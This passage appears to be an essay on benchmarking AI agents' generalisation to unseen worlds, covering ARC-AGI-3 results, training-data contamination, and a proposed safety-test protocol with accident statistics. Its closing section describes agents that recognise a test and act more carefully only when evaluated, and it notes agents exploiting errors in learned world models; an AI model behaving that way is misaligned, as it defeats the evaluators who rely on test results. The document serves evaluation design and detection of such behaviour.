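When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models, with 0.50 per cent. The other three scored between 0.10 and 0.40 per cent.

Those scores are now out of date. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in September. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 per cent and GPT-6.2 100 per cent. Many smaller or cheaper models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.82 per cent in October.

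GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the GPT-6 family, was also efficient. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human reference on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

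The records of play suggest that Astra managed this by keeping notes on object positions, the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned, in a compact shorthand it invented for each game. In epistemic POMDP terms, it used its early actions to find out which world it was in, then used what it had learned to choose its later ones.

### The same model with and without its memory

An agent's score depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the provider's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

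Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores from both for several newer models. The table combines them with the foundation's results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent. Scores differ most between the two harnesses when the model reasons little before each move. At its "low" setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the other.

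ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair comparison between companies, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers fit the harness to each model. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things. A person playing a new game doesn't lose their train of thought after every move, so the higher scores are better evidence of whether these models can learn an unfamiliar world. For a safety test, evaluators should use the software the agent will run with in practice, because a robot that forgets between actions that the blue tile was a pit will behave differently from one that remembers.

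Models from outside the leading companies can also play the hidden games. Faisal reports that the competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which reached 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard using an openly available language model, one graphics processor and nine hours of computing time. The agent tests its ideas about a game in short bursts of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out in files it can consult later. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so the agent could learn about a game only while playing it.

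### New rules in a familiar format

The games in ARC-AGI-3 differ almost entirely in their rules and goals. They all use the same grid, colours and small set of controls, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception. In Kirk and colleagues' classification, the dynamics and reward vary from game to game, while the form of the observation stays fixed. A score of 100 per cent is therefore no evidence that an agent could handle fog, glare, a new camera angle or a cup of an unfamiliar shape.

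SIMA 2's held-out games differ from its training games in nearly the opposite way. Their graphics, menus and controls were new to the agent, but much of what works in *Valheim* also works in *ASKA*. Neither benchmark tests how an agent copes when appearance and rules are unfamiliar at the same time, as they would be for a household robot using an induction hob for the first time.

Both benchmarks also leave out most of what matters for safety. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that counting actions accounts for risk, because an agent that acts less is less exposed to hazards. This holds if every action is about equally risky, but an agent that crosses a room in four steps by knocking over a vase scores higher than one that takes six steps to walk around it. The squared formula makes this worse by sharply penalising extra moves used for checking. If people need 10 actions and a careful agent uses 13, its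 score for the level falls to 59 per cent.

This does not matter much in the games, because an agent can usually undo a mistake or restart the level. The same habits could be dangerous where mistakes are permanent. ARC Prize acknowledges that the benchmark's format is narrow and that its games, unlike the real world, are predictable and have definite endings.

ARC-AGI-3 also does not test for goal misgeneralisation. The agent has to infer the goal, and reaching the next level confirms that it guessed correctly. To detect a wrong goal, evaluators would need a game in which pursuing either of two goals led to success for several levels, after which the two goals required different actions.

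### What "unseen" means for a model that has read the web

Avalon's agents started with no knowledge, so any world outside their training was new to them in every respect. SIMA 2 and the models that play ARC-AGI-3 had already learned from enormous amounts of text and pictures before they controlled a player. SIMA 2 had never acted in *Minecraft*, but Gemini's training data certainly included descriptions of it. A model can learn from a guide that wood comes before stone tools and that zombies are dangerous, which a beginner has to discover by playing.

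The SIMA Team chose *Minecraft* partly to find out how far SIMA 2 could rely on Gemini's prior knowledge of the game. It chose *ASKA* because the game was recent. But *ASKA* had been publicly available since June 2024, about a year and a half before the paper appeared, so players had plenty of time to publish guides and videos. The table separates what was new about each world from what the underlying model might already have learned about it.

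| World | New to the agent | Possibly familiar from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| *Minecraft* | Controlling the player | Names, recipes, strategies, videos |
| *ASKA* | Controls, menus and graphics | Some guides and videos, and similar games |
| Genie 3 scenes | The particular place | Photographs and films of similar places |
| Hidden ARC-AGI-3 games | Rules and goals | The 25 public games, and any imitations |

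The SIMA Team tested ordinary Gemini models, which had not been trained in games, on the ten worlds in which SIMA 2 had trained. Even after considerable work on the prompts, Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of tasks and the larger Pro model in 7.0 per cent. These models could presumably have explained what a pickaxe is for, but they could not reliably walk to a rock and use one. SIMA 2's success in new games therefore combines control skills from its training games with knowledge from pretraining, and a single success rate doesn't measure how much each contributed.

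The two earlier ARC tests provide direct evidence of how hard it is to keep a test out of a model's training data. Their puzzles are grids of numbers, which people see as colours on a screen. The foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think such grids without mentioning ARC or the colours, but in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a strong sign that the training data contained many ARC puzzles.

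The official test puzzles were secret, so the model can't have memorised their answers. But a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. A secret puzzle will then closely resemble something in the training data. Tests on held-out seeds have the same weakness.

Could the same process explain the 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3? ARC Prize notes that agents cannot memorise the hidden games, and these games also differ from the public ones by design. An early experiment showed that tuning to known games does not automatically carry over to others. Researchers built harnesses for the only three public games they had seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0 per cent on another game.

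A company that trained its model on thousands of invented games in the ARC format would cover far more of the possible games than those researchers did, and nobody could tell from scores alone whether it had trained this way. Even so, the models solve hidden games without being shown the rules, and they use fewer actions than people need. Practice on similar games may have taught them how to explore a grid world, but they still have to work out each game's rules as they play. It is uncertain how well that ability would carry over to worlds in a different format.

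### Is knowledge from pretraining a kind of cheating?

People don't start from nothing either. The newcomers to *ASKA* had played other games and knew what a campfire was. An agent will also keep its pretraining when it is deployed. If a robot can clear an unfamiliar kitchen because its model was trained on thousands of cooking videos, that ability is just as useful to its owner. On this view, evaluators should test the whole system, regardless of where its knowledge came from.

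That is right for a claim about performance in one place, but it is less convincing when evaluators use one world to predict behaviour in another. *Minecraft* is among the most thoroughly documented games, whereas a hospital's storeroom may not appear in any guide or video. An agent that does well in *Minecraft* because of what it has read may do much worse in the storeroom, and evaluators could not tell this from its *Minecraft* score.

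An agent can also rely on prior knowledge instead of checking how a world works. Suppose evaluators alter *Minecraft* so that coal explodes when the player strikes it. An agent that has read many guides may go straight for the coal, while one that knows nothing about the game might look more carefully or try a safer block first. The more a model knows about the usual rules, the more useful it is to test it in a world that looks familiar but breaks them. Adding another famous game with its usual rules would not reveal this weakness.

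Evaluators can at least estimate a model's prior knowledge of a world by showing it screenshots before it plays and asking it to name the objects, explain the controls and predict what actions will do. If it correctly answers questions about things the screenshots don't show, the world is not new to it. Wrong answers are weaker evidence that the world is new, because knowledge that doesn't show up in the model's answers may still influence its play.

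Evaluators can also compare a familiar world with a disguised version of it. If an agent's success rate in *Minecraft* falls only from 60 to 55 per cent when they change every name and texture, its skill does not depend much on recognising the game. If it falls to 15 per cent, the agent was probably relying on what it had read about the game, although the new textures could also have made objects harder to see. People who know the original game could play both versions to check for this.

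Pretraining also complicates the definition of open-world generalisation, which refers to variations that the trainers did not enumerate. Nobody who trains a model on a large part of the web can enumerate what is in it, so almost any test would qualify, even one whose solutions were in the training data. For these models, evaluators also need positive evidence that the variation was not in the training data. The best evidence is that the world did not exist when the data was collected, or that nobody outside the evaluation team had seen it.

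To test a commercial model on the semi-private games, evaluators have to send every frame to the company's computers, and the foundation acknowledges a small risk that the games will leak. The fully private games avoid this risk because competition entries run offline, but this requirement excludes any model whose owner won't hand it over. Hidden worlds gradually become less secret as evaluators use them, so evaluators need a steady supply of new ones. According to Faisal, the foundation already plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require an agent to invent new ideas.

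## How a test in visually varied worlds could be built

A test of open-world generalisation has to measure an agent's skill, goal and safety in the same unfamiliar places. The table compares existing benchmarks on five requirements. *Held-out worlds* are places where the agent has not trained. *Separable factors* let an experimenter change one thing at a time. A *goal probe* distinguishes between two goals that called for the same behaviour in training. A *cost signal* measures harm separately from reward, and a *human reference* shows how well people do.

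| Benchmark | Held-out worlds | Separable factors | Goal probe | Cost signal | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Procgen | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Obstacle Tower | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| KAGE-Bench | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| HackAtari | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CoinRun with moved coins | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
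| AI Safety Gridworlds | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| CRAX | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Diabetes simulator | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Avalon | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| BASALT | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| SIMA 2's held-out games | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

No benchmark in the table has both a full goal probe and a cost signal. An evaluator can therefore find out that an agent pursues the wrong goal, or that it does damage, but not whether pursuing the wrong goal causes the damage.

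Some recent robot benchmarks come closer. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates tabletop scenes for robot arms, checks safety limits at every time step and keeps the hardest tasks, such as steering around unfamiliar objects in a human hand, out of the training data. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 66 hazardous scenarios whose layout, instruction and camera picture can be changed separately. Changes to the layout or picture reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes VLA-Arena, whose 170 tasks cover both safety and extrapolation. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents train with goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the map and are tested with them near the edges, with a cost signal throughout.

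These designs still lack a goal probe like the one in CoinRun, so the protocol proposed below adds one. Researchers have already tried most of the protocol's parts separately.

### A task that means the same everywhere

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of water to the person who asked for it. The task makes sense in a flat, a hospital, a ship's galley or a medieval hall, and spilling the water, breaking something or bumping into a bystander is harmful in all of them. The simulator can detect these events from contact forces, falling objects and the amount of water left in the cup, regardless of how the world looks. A rule such as "keep off the red tiles" depends on appearance, so it would lose its meaning in a building where the red floor is just carpet.

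Each delivery gives a reward of 1, and each accident a cost of 1. In training, the person who asked always sits at a table, so "take the cup to the person" and "take the cup to the table" lead to the same behaviour. In some test worlds, the person stands by a window and the table is empty. The instruction names the person, so the intended goal is settled in advance. If the robot stops to ask where the cup should go, the evaluators record this separately from choosing the wrong goal.

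Every test world needs at least one safe solution, because an accident in a world without one reveals little about the agent. A planning program that knows the position of every object can check whether a safe solution exists. Cui and colleagues already use such a program to produce their training data. A person marks a few key positions of the robot's hand, the planner computes a collision-free path between them, and people screen the results. This takes 1.8 minutes of human work per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the robot by hand.

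People should then attempt the same worlds with the robot's camera and controls, because the planner shows that a safe route exists but not whether a person can find one from the camera images.

### How many worlds to train on

The evaluators need separate sets of worlds for training, validation and testing. Agents learn in the training worlds. Developers use the validation worlds to choose settings and decide which saved version of an agent to enter. The evaluators use the hidden test worlds only for the final score. Keeping validation separate avoids the problem in KAGE-Bench, where each agent's published score is the best it reached on the test itself.

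In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of training scenes affects success in new ones. A language model turned task descriptions into scene plans, a 3D generator made the objects and backgrounds, and an ordinary simulator handled the physics. In each of the 100 scenes, a robot arm had to put one named object on another while ignoring distractors.

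The researchers started with a model trained to imitate demonstrations. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on up to 50 scenes and tested it on 50 others. The table shows averages over three training runs, each with a different random selection of scenes.

| Training scenes | Success, training scenes | Success, held-out scenes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% | 41.1 |
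| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% | 27.4 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% | 14.6 |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% | 2.6 |

Before this training, the model succeeded in 9.6 per cent of episodes on the held-out scenes. Training on even one scene helped a great deal, and training on more scenes helped further. As the number of training scenes rose from 1 to 25, the gap in success rate between training and held-out scenes fell by 34.4 points, because success rose by 24.4 points on held-out scenes and fell by 10 points on training scenes.

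From 25 to 50 scenes, the gap fell by another 4.1 points while held-out success rose by only 0.3, so the gap alone would overstate progress.

Training success fell because the total amount of practice was fixed, so an agent with 50 scenes practised in each one about a fiftieth as much as an agent with a single scene. With more computing power, held-out success might have kept rising beyond 25 scenes. Twenty-five scenes is therefore not a general target, and agents in some Procgen games needed up to 10,000 levels. Choi and colleagues studied one kind of task with a pretrained model, and they mainly varied the background and the objects.

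Their results on scenes from other sources matter more for designing a test. One set of 25 scenes used objects from a different 3D generator. Agents trained on 50 scenes succeeded in 63.3 per cent of episodes in this set, so their gap was 17.2 points instead of 2.6. Some of the drop may be because these scenes are harder, which is difficult to judge because nobody trained an agent on them for comparison. Still, a test that used only the original generator would have missed the drop.

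Splitting the worlds by random seed is not enough, because the same chair or floor plan can appear on both sides of the split. The evaluators should first divide the objects, textures and floor plans into three separate sets, then generate worlds from each set. For the most demanding part of the test, a separate team should build the worlds with different software.

### Four grades of novelty

The hidden worlds fall into four grades, so that evaluators can see where performance drops.

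| Grade | What is new | What stays familiar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layouts | Positions of walls, furniture and people | Objects, materials and rules | The person sits around a corner |
| New appearance | Materials, colours and lighting | Layout, objects and rules | A training kitchen at night |
| New objects and rules | Shapes of objects and how they behave | The general type of building | A sliding door, a cup without a handle |
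| Wholly new worlds | All of these together | The task and the definition of harm | A ship's galley from another team |

The grades describe what changes and do not rank the worlds by difficulty. An agent may cope with a sliding door and still fail when the lights are off.

Within the first three grades, the evaluators add pairs of scenes that differ in one factor, like the pairs in KAGE-Bench. Both scenes in a pair start with the robot, the cup and the people in the same places. The factor may be irrelevant to the task, such as the wallpaper, or relevant, such as a puddle on the floor. A good agent behaves the same with either wallpaper but slows down or goes around the puddle.

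Two changes that are harmless separately can cause failures together. A robot might avoid a glass bowl in daylight and an opaque bowl in the dark, yet hit a glass bowl in the dark. Six factors make only 15 pairs, so the evaluators can test each pair at least a few times.

### Separating failures of sight from failures of control

If the robot hits the bowl, it may have failed to see the bowl, or it may have seen it and steered badly. To find out which, the developers train a second agent with the same algorithm but give it the true positions of objects instead of the camera image. This agent should receive the positions of only those objects that the camera could show. Otherwise it would also know about a person behind a wall, and the comparison would be unfair.

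| Agent with true positions | Agent with camera | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The camera agent misreads the picture |
| Fails | Fails | The agents have not learned to move or plan well enough |
| Fails | Succeeds | Chance, or a difference between the two training runs |

Tomilin and colleagues made a similar comparison in CRAX, where agents earned less reward from pictures than from sensor readings, though these readings did not give the complete state. The task and the learning method stayed the same, so most of the drop must come from learning from pictures. Agents also did worse with a camera that watched the robot from outside than with one on the robot, and with the outside view no method learned to push a block to its goal.

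Comparing the two agents on a single accident is less certain because they have separate networks and may have learned different habits. Developers should train several agents of each kind and compare the averages.

### Reporting five results

The evaluators report success, goal choice, cost, abstention and progress separately for every grade, because in a single score a fast delivery could make up for a broken bowl. Goal choice is the share of deliveries that go to the person when the table is empty. Abstention is how often the robot stops or asks for help. Progress is the share of the route the robot completes, which shows when a robot looks safe because it hardly moves.

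Lyu and colleagues sort episodes into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. In their experiments, even the strongest robot model often completed tasks unsafely, and weaker models failed more dangerously.

They also measure close calls by adding a warning zone around each hazard. Let q be the robot's distance from a person minus the smallest permitted distance. A negative q is a violation. A q between 0 and a margin ε is a warning, and its cost grows with ε − q. *Risk exposure time* is the number of time steps the robot spends in any warning zone or in violation.

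Suppose the smallest permitted distance is 10 centimetres and ε is 20. One robot passes a person at 15 centimetres and is clear after 2 time steps, while another stays at 15 centimetres for 40 time steps. Neither violates the limit, but their exposure times are 2 and 40, and the second robot depends much more on the person keeping still.

Choi and colleagues classified failures in another way that suits a goal probe. In 120 trials on a real robot, their trained agent succeeded in 75 per cent, failed through clumsy execution in 18.3 per cent, and misinterpreted the task in 6.7 per cent, for example by going for the wrong object. The success rate alone would not have distinguished the two kinds of failure.

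### Why to count worlds instead of episodes

Suppose evaluators run 100 episodes in each of 10 kitchens, and one kitchen has a glass door that the robot cannot see. The robot may hit that door 100 times. The evaluators have 1,000 episodes, but only 10 kitchens from which to estimate how common such doors are.

The usual correction is

effective number of episodes = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the total number of episodes, m is the number in each world, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same world. If ρ is 0, every episode counts in full. If ρ is 1, only the number of worlds counts.

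The correlation between attempts at the same world can be high. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery by language-model agents, had two agents attempt each of 80 simulated worlds three times. The correlations were 0.66 and 0.69. An agent that solved a world on its first attempt solved it again 70 per cent of the time, while one that failed at first solved it later 6 per cent of the time.

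With a correlation of 0.66, the 1,000 episodes in 10 kitchens would be equivalent to about 15 independent ones, whereas all 1,000 would be independent if each took place in a different kitchen. The correlation may differ for robots, but evaluators can estimate it by running several episodes in each of a few worlds before the main test.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in language tests with several questions about the same passage. Treating the questions as independent made the standard error in one reading test about a third of what it should have been. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) applies the point to factory robots that work through a series of jobs without a reset. A misplaced part can spoil the next job, so the whole run has to count as one observation. The paper also warns that corrections for such dependence can be unreliable with only a few runs.

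Repeated episodes are still useful for comparing agents on a fixed list of tasks. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot agents that use GPT-6, ran 19 predictable tasks once each and spent 92 episodes on 23 less predictable ones. With these 111 episodes, the overall score varied less than it did with three runs of all 42 tasks, which took 126. But repeating familiar tasks cannot replace testing in new worlds when the aim is to predict how an agent will behave in untested places.

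Two agents should also face the same worlds, so that evaluators can compare them world by world. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference without extra runs.

### How many training runs

Evaluators need only one trained agent to find out whether that agent is safe to use. To judge a training method, they have to use it to train several agents, each from a different random seed.

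Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their methods 20 times on the easiest version of eight tasks. They calculated how uncertain the average score would have been with fewer runs. With two runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean. It narrowed to ±40 per cent with three runs and ±22 per cent with five, and improved only slowly after that.

A narrow interval from a few seeds can be misleading. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to give similar results. In the hardest tasks, the agent learned nothing useful in an occasional run, and even with 20 seeds the interval was about 30 per cent of the mean.

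Ten seeds are a reasonable minimum for comparing average scores, but are too few to rule out an occasional dangerous agent. If all ten agents behave well, the method could still produce a bad one in up to about 26 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence.

### What zero accidents can prove

The figure of 26 per cent comes from a formula that works equally well for worlds. Suppose an agent has an accident in a share p of all worlds like those in the test. The probability that it gets through n independent worlds without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence makes this probability equal to 0.05:

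p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Worlds without an accident | Highest plausible accident rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials and warn against calling a treatment harmless just because a few patients had no bad reaction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same 3/n rule as a standard tool for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial.

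A single accident raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent for 300 worlds. The evaluators have to fix the number of worlds in advance, because the formula no longer holds if they stop as soon as the results look good or replace a world after an accident.

The bound applies separately to each grade. If 300 worlds are divided equally among the four grades, a grade with no accidents in its 75 worlds has a bound of about 4 per cent. A bound of 1 per cent for every grade would take about 1,200 worlds in total.

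More importantly, the n worlds have to be a fair sample of the places where the robot will work. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) state a similar assumption for their safety guarantees, that the behaviour sampled in training has to be representative of behaviour in use. If a robot has no accidents in a thousand generated kitchens, the bound applies only to kitchens from that generator. If none of those kitchens contains a glass door, the bound does not cover glass doors. For the wholly new worlds, which no one can sample at random, 3/n is best read as the least uncertainty an evaluator could honestly report.

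### Two agents with the same reward

The following numbers are invented. Two agents each carry a cup once in each of the same 300 hidden worlds, 75 from each grade. In every world, the person is standing somewhere and the table is empty. Each agent delivers the cup in 240 worlds, so each has an average reward of 0.80.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers without an accident | 237 | 216 |
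| Delivers, but has an accident | 3 | 24 |
| Stops and asks for help | 39 | 0 |
| Takes the cup to the empty table | 6 | 42 |
| Fails in another way | 15 | 18 |
| **Worlds with an accident, all outcomes** | **12** | **36** |
| **Average share of route completed** | **90%** | **88%** |

Agent A usually asks when it is unsure, while agent B usually goes to the table. Both complete most of the route, so standing still does not explain agent A's better record.

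Suppose agents A and B are tested in the same 300 worlds. Both have an accident in 6 worlds, only A in another 6, and only B in another 30, so A has accidents in 4 per cent of worlds and B in 12 per cent. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 12. With the same rates in only 30 worlds, the interval would run from about −4 to 20, and the evaluators could not tell which agent was safer.

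The grades show where the difference arises.

| Worlds with an accident, out of 75 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| New layouts | 1 | 1 |
| New appearance | 2 | 4 |
| New objects and rules | 4 | 12 |
| Wholly new worlds | 5 | 19 |

In a test with new layouts alone, the agents would have appeared equally safe. Suppose a version of agent B given the true positions still has accidents in 17 of the 75 wholly new worlds. A better camera would then help little, and the developers should work on how the robot moves near people and objects.

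Agent A is safer than agent B, but it may not be safe enough. If the limit is 0.05 accidents per episode, agent A's measured rate of 0.04 is below the limit, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.06. The evaluators would need to measure the same rate across more than 1,000 worlds to show that agent A meets the limit.

### Can a generated world replace a simulator?

Building a thousand varied worlds by hand is slow, but a learned model could generate some or all of each world. Choi and colleagues generated only the objects and backgrounds and left the physics to a conventional simulator. In a fully generated world, such as those of Genie 3, a learned model also predicts what happens after each action. It might predict that a cup passes through a table or that a broken bowl becomes whole again, which would make the count of accidents wrong.

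Several recent studies compared robots' success in learned world models with their success in reality. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used Google DeepMind's video model Veo to test eight versions of a program that controls a two-armed robot, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked the versions accurately on familiar kinds of scene but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved in reality.

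The team then edited the starting pictures to add new backgrounds, distracting toys or unfamiliar objects to handle, and rebuilt the scenes with real props. For the strongest version of the program, the video model correctly predicted that distractors would do the least harm and unfamiliar objects the most. It also exposed an apparent goal failure, in which the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a familiar banana.

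The same method found unsafe behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot touched a person's hand next to the block, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team discovered the first behaviour without putting a real hand at risk, and saw both again when they repeated the scenes with real props.

The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the videos. Sometimes an object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling another. Carrying a cup across a building takes much longer, which gives such errors time to accumulate.

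Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *GigaWorld-1*, using seven video models and a large set of entries to a public competition. People judged whether each generated episode ended like the real one. Several models produced convincing short clips but failed to keep objects or the viewpoint consistent over 40 seconds. Some automatic quality measures were misleading for choosing a model. A measure of background steadiness, for example, had a correlation of −0.45 with the human ratings, because a frozen picture scores well on it even though it doesn't respond to the robot's actions.

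Other results from 2026 vary widely:

- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success for six robot programs. But its world model received the actions recorded in the real trials, so the programs never had to react to generated pictures.
- *PrimeSim* (2026) let eight programs act inside its learned world and ranked them exactly as a conventional simulator did, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. Another learned world underrated the three best programs by 12 to 18 points.
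- In *GroundedDream* (2026), two learned worlds overrated success, especially for the weaker versions of a program, so the differences between versions looked smaller than they were.
- *DreamTrue* (2026) traces a similar error to failed grasps that the world model showed as successful. Its own training method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

For a safety test, the most worrying error is a model showing success when the task should fail. *MiraBench* (2026) altered tasks so that they should fail and checked whether models still showed them succeeding. One model showed success in 60 per cent of its clips and another in none, although each was tested on only about 30 clips. A model that shows a failed grasp as successful may also show a dropped glass as safely delivered.

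A world model that ranks today's agents correctly may still rank the next one wrongly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a world model tuned on familiar agents may give inaccurate results for an agent that behaves differently. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds that an agent trained inside a learned world can exploit that world's errors. Developers should therefore never train an agent in the world model that evaluators will use to test it.

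The evidence supports using fully generated worlds to search for failures, which evaluators then repeat in a conventional simulator or with real props. It does not yet support using them alone to show that accidents are rare. Evaluators can estimate how often generated worlds miss accidents by recreating known ones. If only 70 of 100 real accidents also occur in the generated versions, finding no accidents in 300 worlds limits the true rate to about 1.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. This limit assumes that generated worlds miss new kinds of accident no more often than known ones.

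Conventional simulators also simplify reality, but training in scenes with generated objects can still prepare robots for it. After training on all 100 scenes, Choi and colleagues' robot succeeded in 75 per cent of trials in 12 real scenes, compared with 21.7 per cent before that training. This is good evidence that the approach works for picking up and placing solid objects, but tasks involving spilled water or sliding doors would need separate tests.

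### Keeping the test worlds hidden

Once a test is public, developers can train on it. Hiding the worlds, as ARC-AGI-3 does with most of its games, prevents direct practice, but a developer who enters 20 versions of an agent and keeps the best has still partly fitted it to the hidden worlds. The evaluators should limit the number of entries, publish how many each developer made, and replace some of the worlds after every round. A few worlds can stay in use so that scores from different rounds can be compared.

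The evaluators also have to decide whether to publish the generator. If they do, developers can train on millions of similar worlds, which makes the first three grades easier. This is fine if the robots also become safer. The evaluators can check by comparing scores in these grades with scores in new worlds built by another team. If scores rise only in the first three grades, the developers have mostly trained their agents to handle this generator's worlds.

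### Realism against knowing the cause

A ship's galley may be a realistic test, but if a robot drops a cup there, the cause could be the lighting, the narrow doorway or the unfamiliar cup. Comparing two scenes that differ only in lighting shows clearly whether lighting affects the robot's performance, but the scenes may be too simple to resemble any place where a robot would work.

The evaluators can use the realistic worlds to find failures and then look for their causes. They copy the galley and replace one new feature at a time with a familiar one. If the robot succeeds with an ordinary cup and fails again when they put the unfamiliar one back, the cup was at least part of the cause. Sometimes several features may matter together and no single replacement will help, so the evaluators have to try combinations. This takes many extra episodes, but only in worlds where the agent has failed.

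These repeats help to explain failures and must not enter the accident rate. Otherwise the most troublesome worlds would count many times over.

### Agents that recognise a test

A robot might behave more carefully when it can detect that it is being tested. A small network trained only to carry cups cannot recognise a test, though it may react to quirks in the simulated images. An agent built on a language model might recognise a safety test from clues such as an oddly empty room with a vase on the edge of every table.

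Adding more test worlds would not help if the agent is careful only in tests. In that case, 3,000 worlds without an accident would provide little evidence about its behaviour in real kitchens, because its behaviour in tests would not represent its behaviour in use.

Evaluators can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by copying the layouts of real buildings, using ordinary requests and hiding the few dangerous scenes among many routine deliveries. They can also ask people, or another model, to tell recordings of tests from recordings of normal use. If these judges can easily tell them apart, the agent may be able to as well. The agent may also notice something the judges miss, so it may recognise a test even when they find the recordings hard to tell apart.

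The most direct check is for the owner to record the same kinds of accidents and close calls once the robot starts work, and compare their rates with those from similar scenes in the test. A higher rate at work could mean that the agent recognised the test or that the simulator was too easy. In either case, the owner should stop relying on the test score until someone has found the cause.
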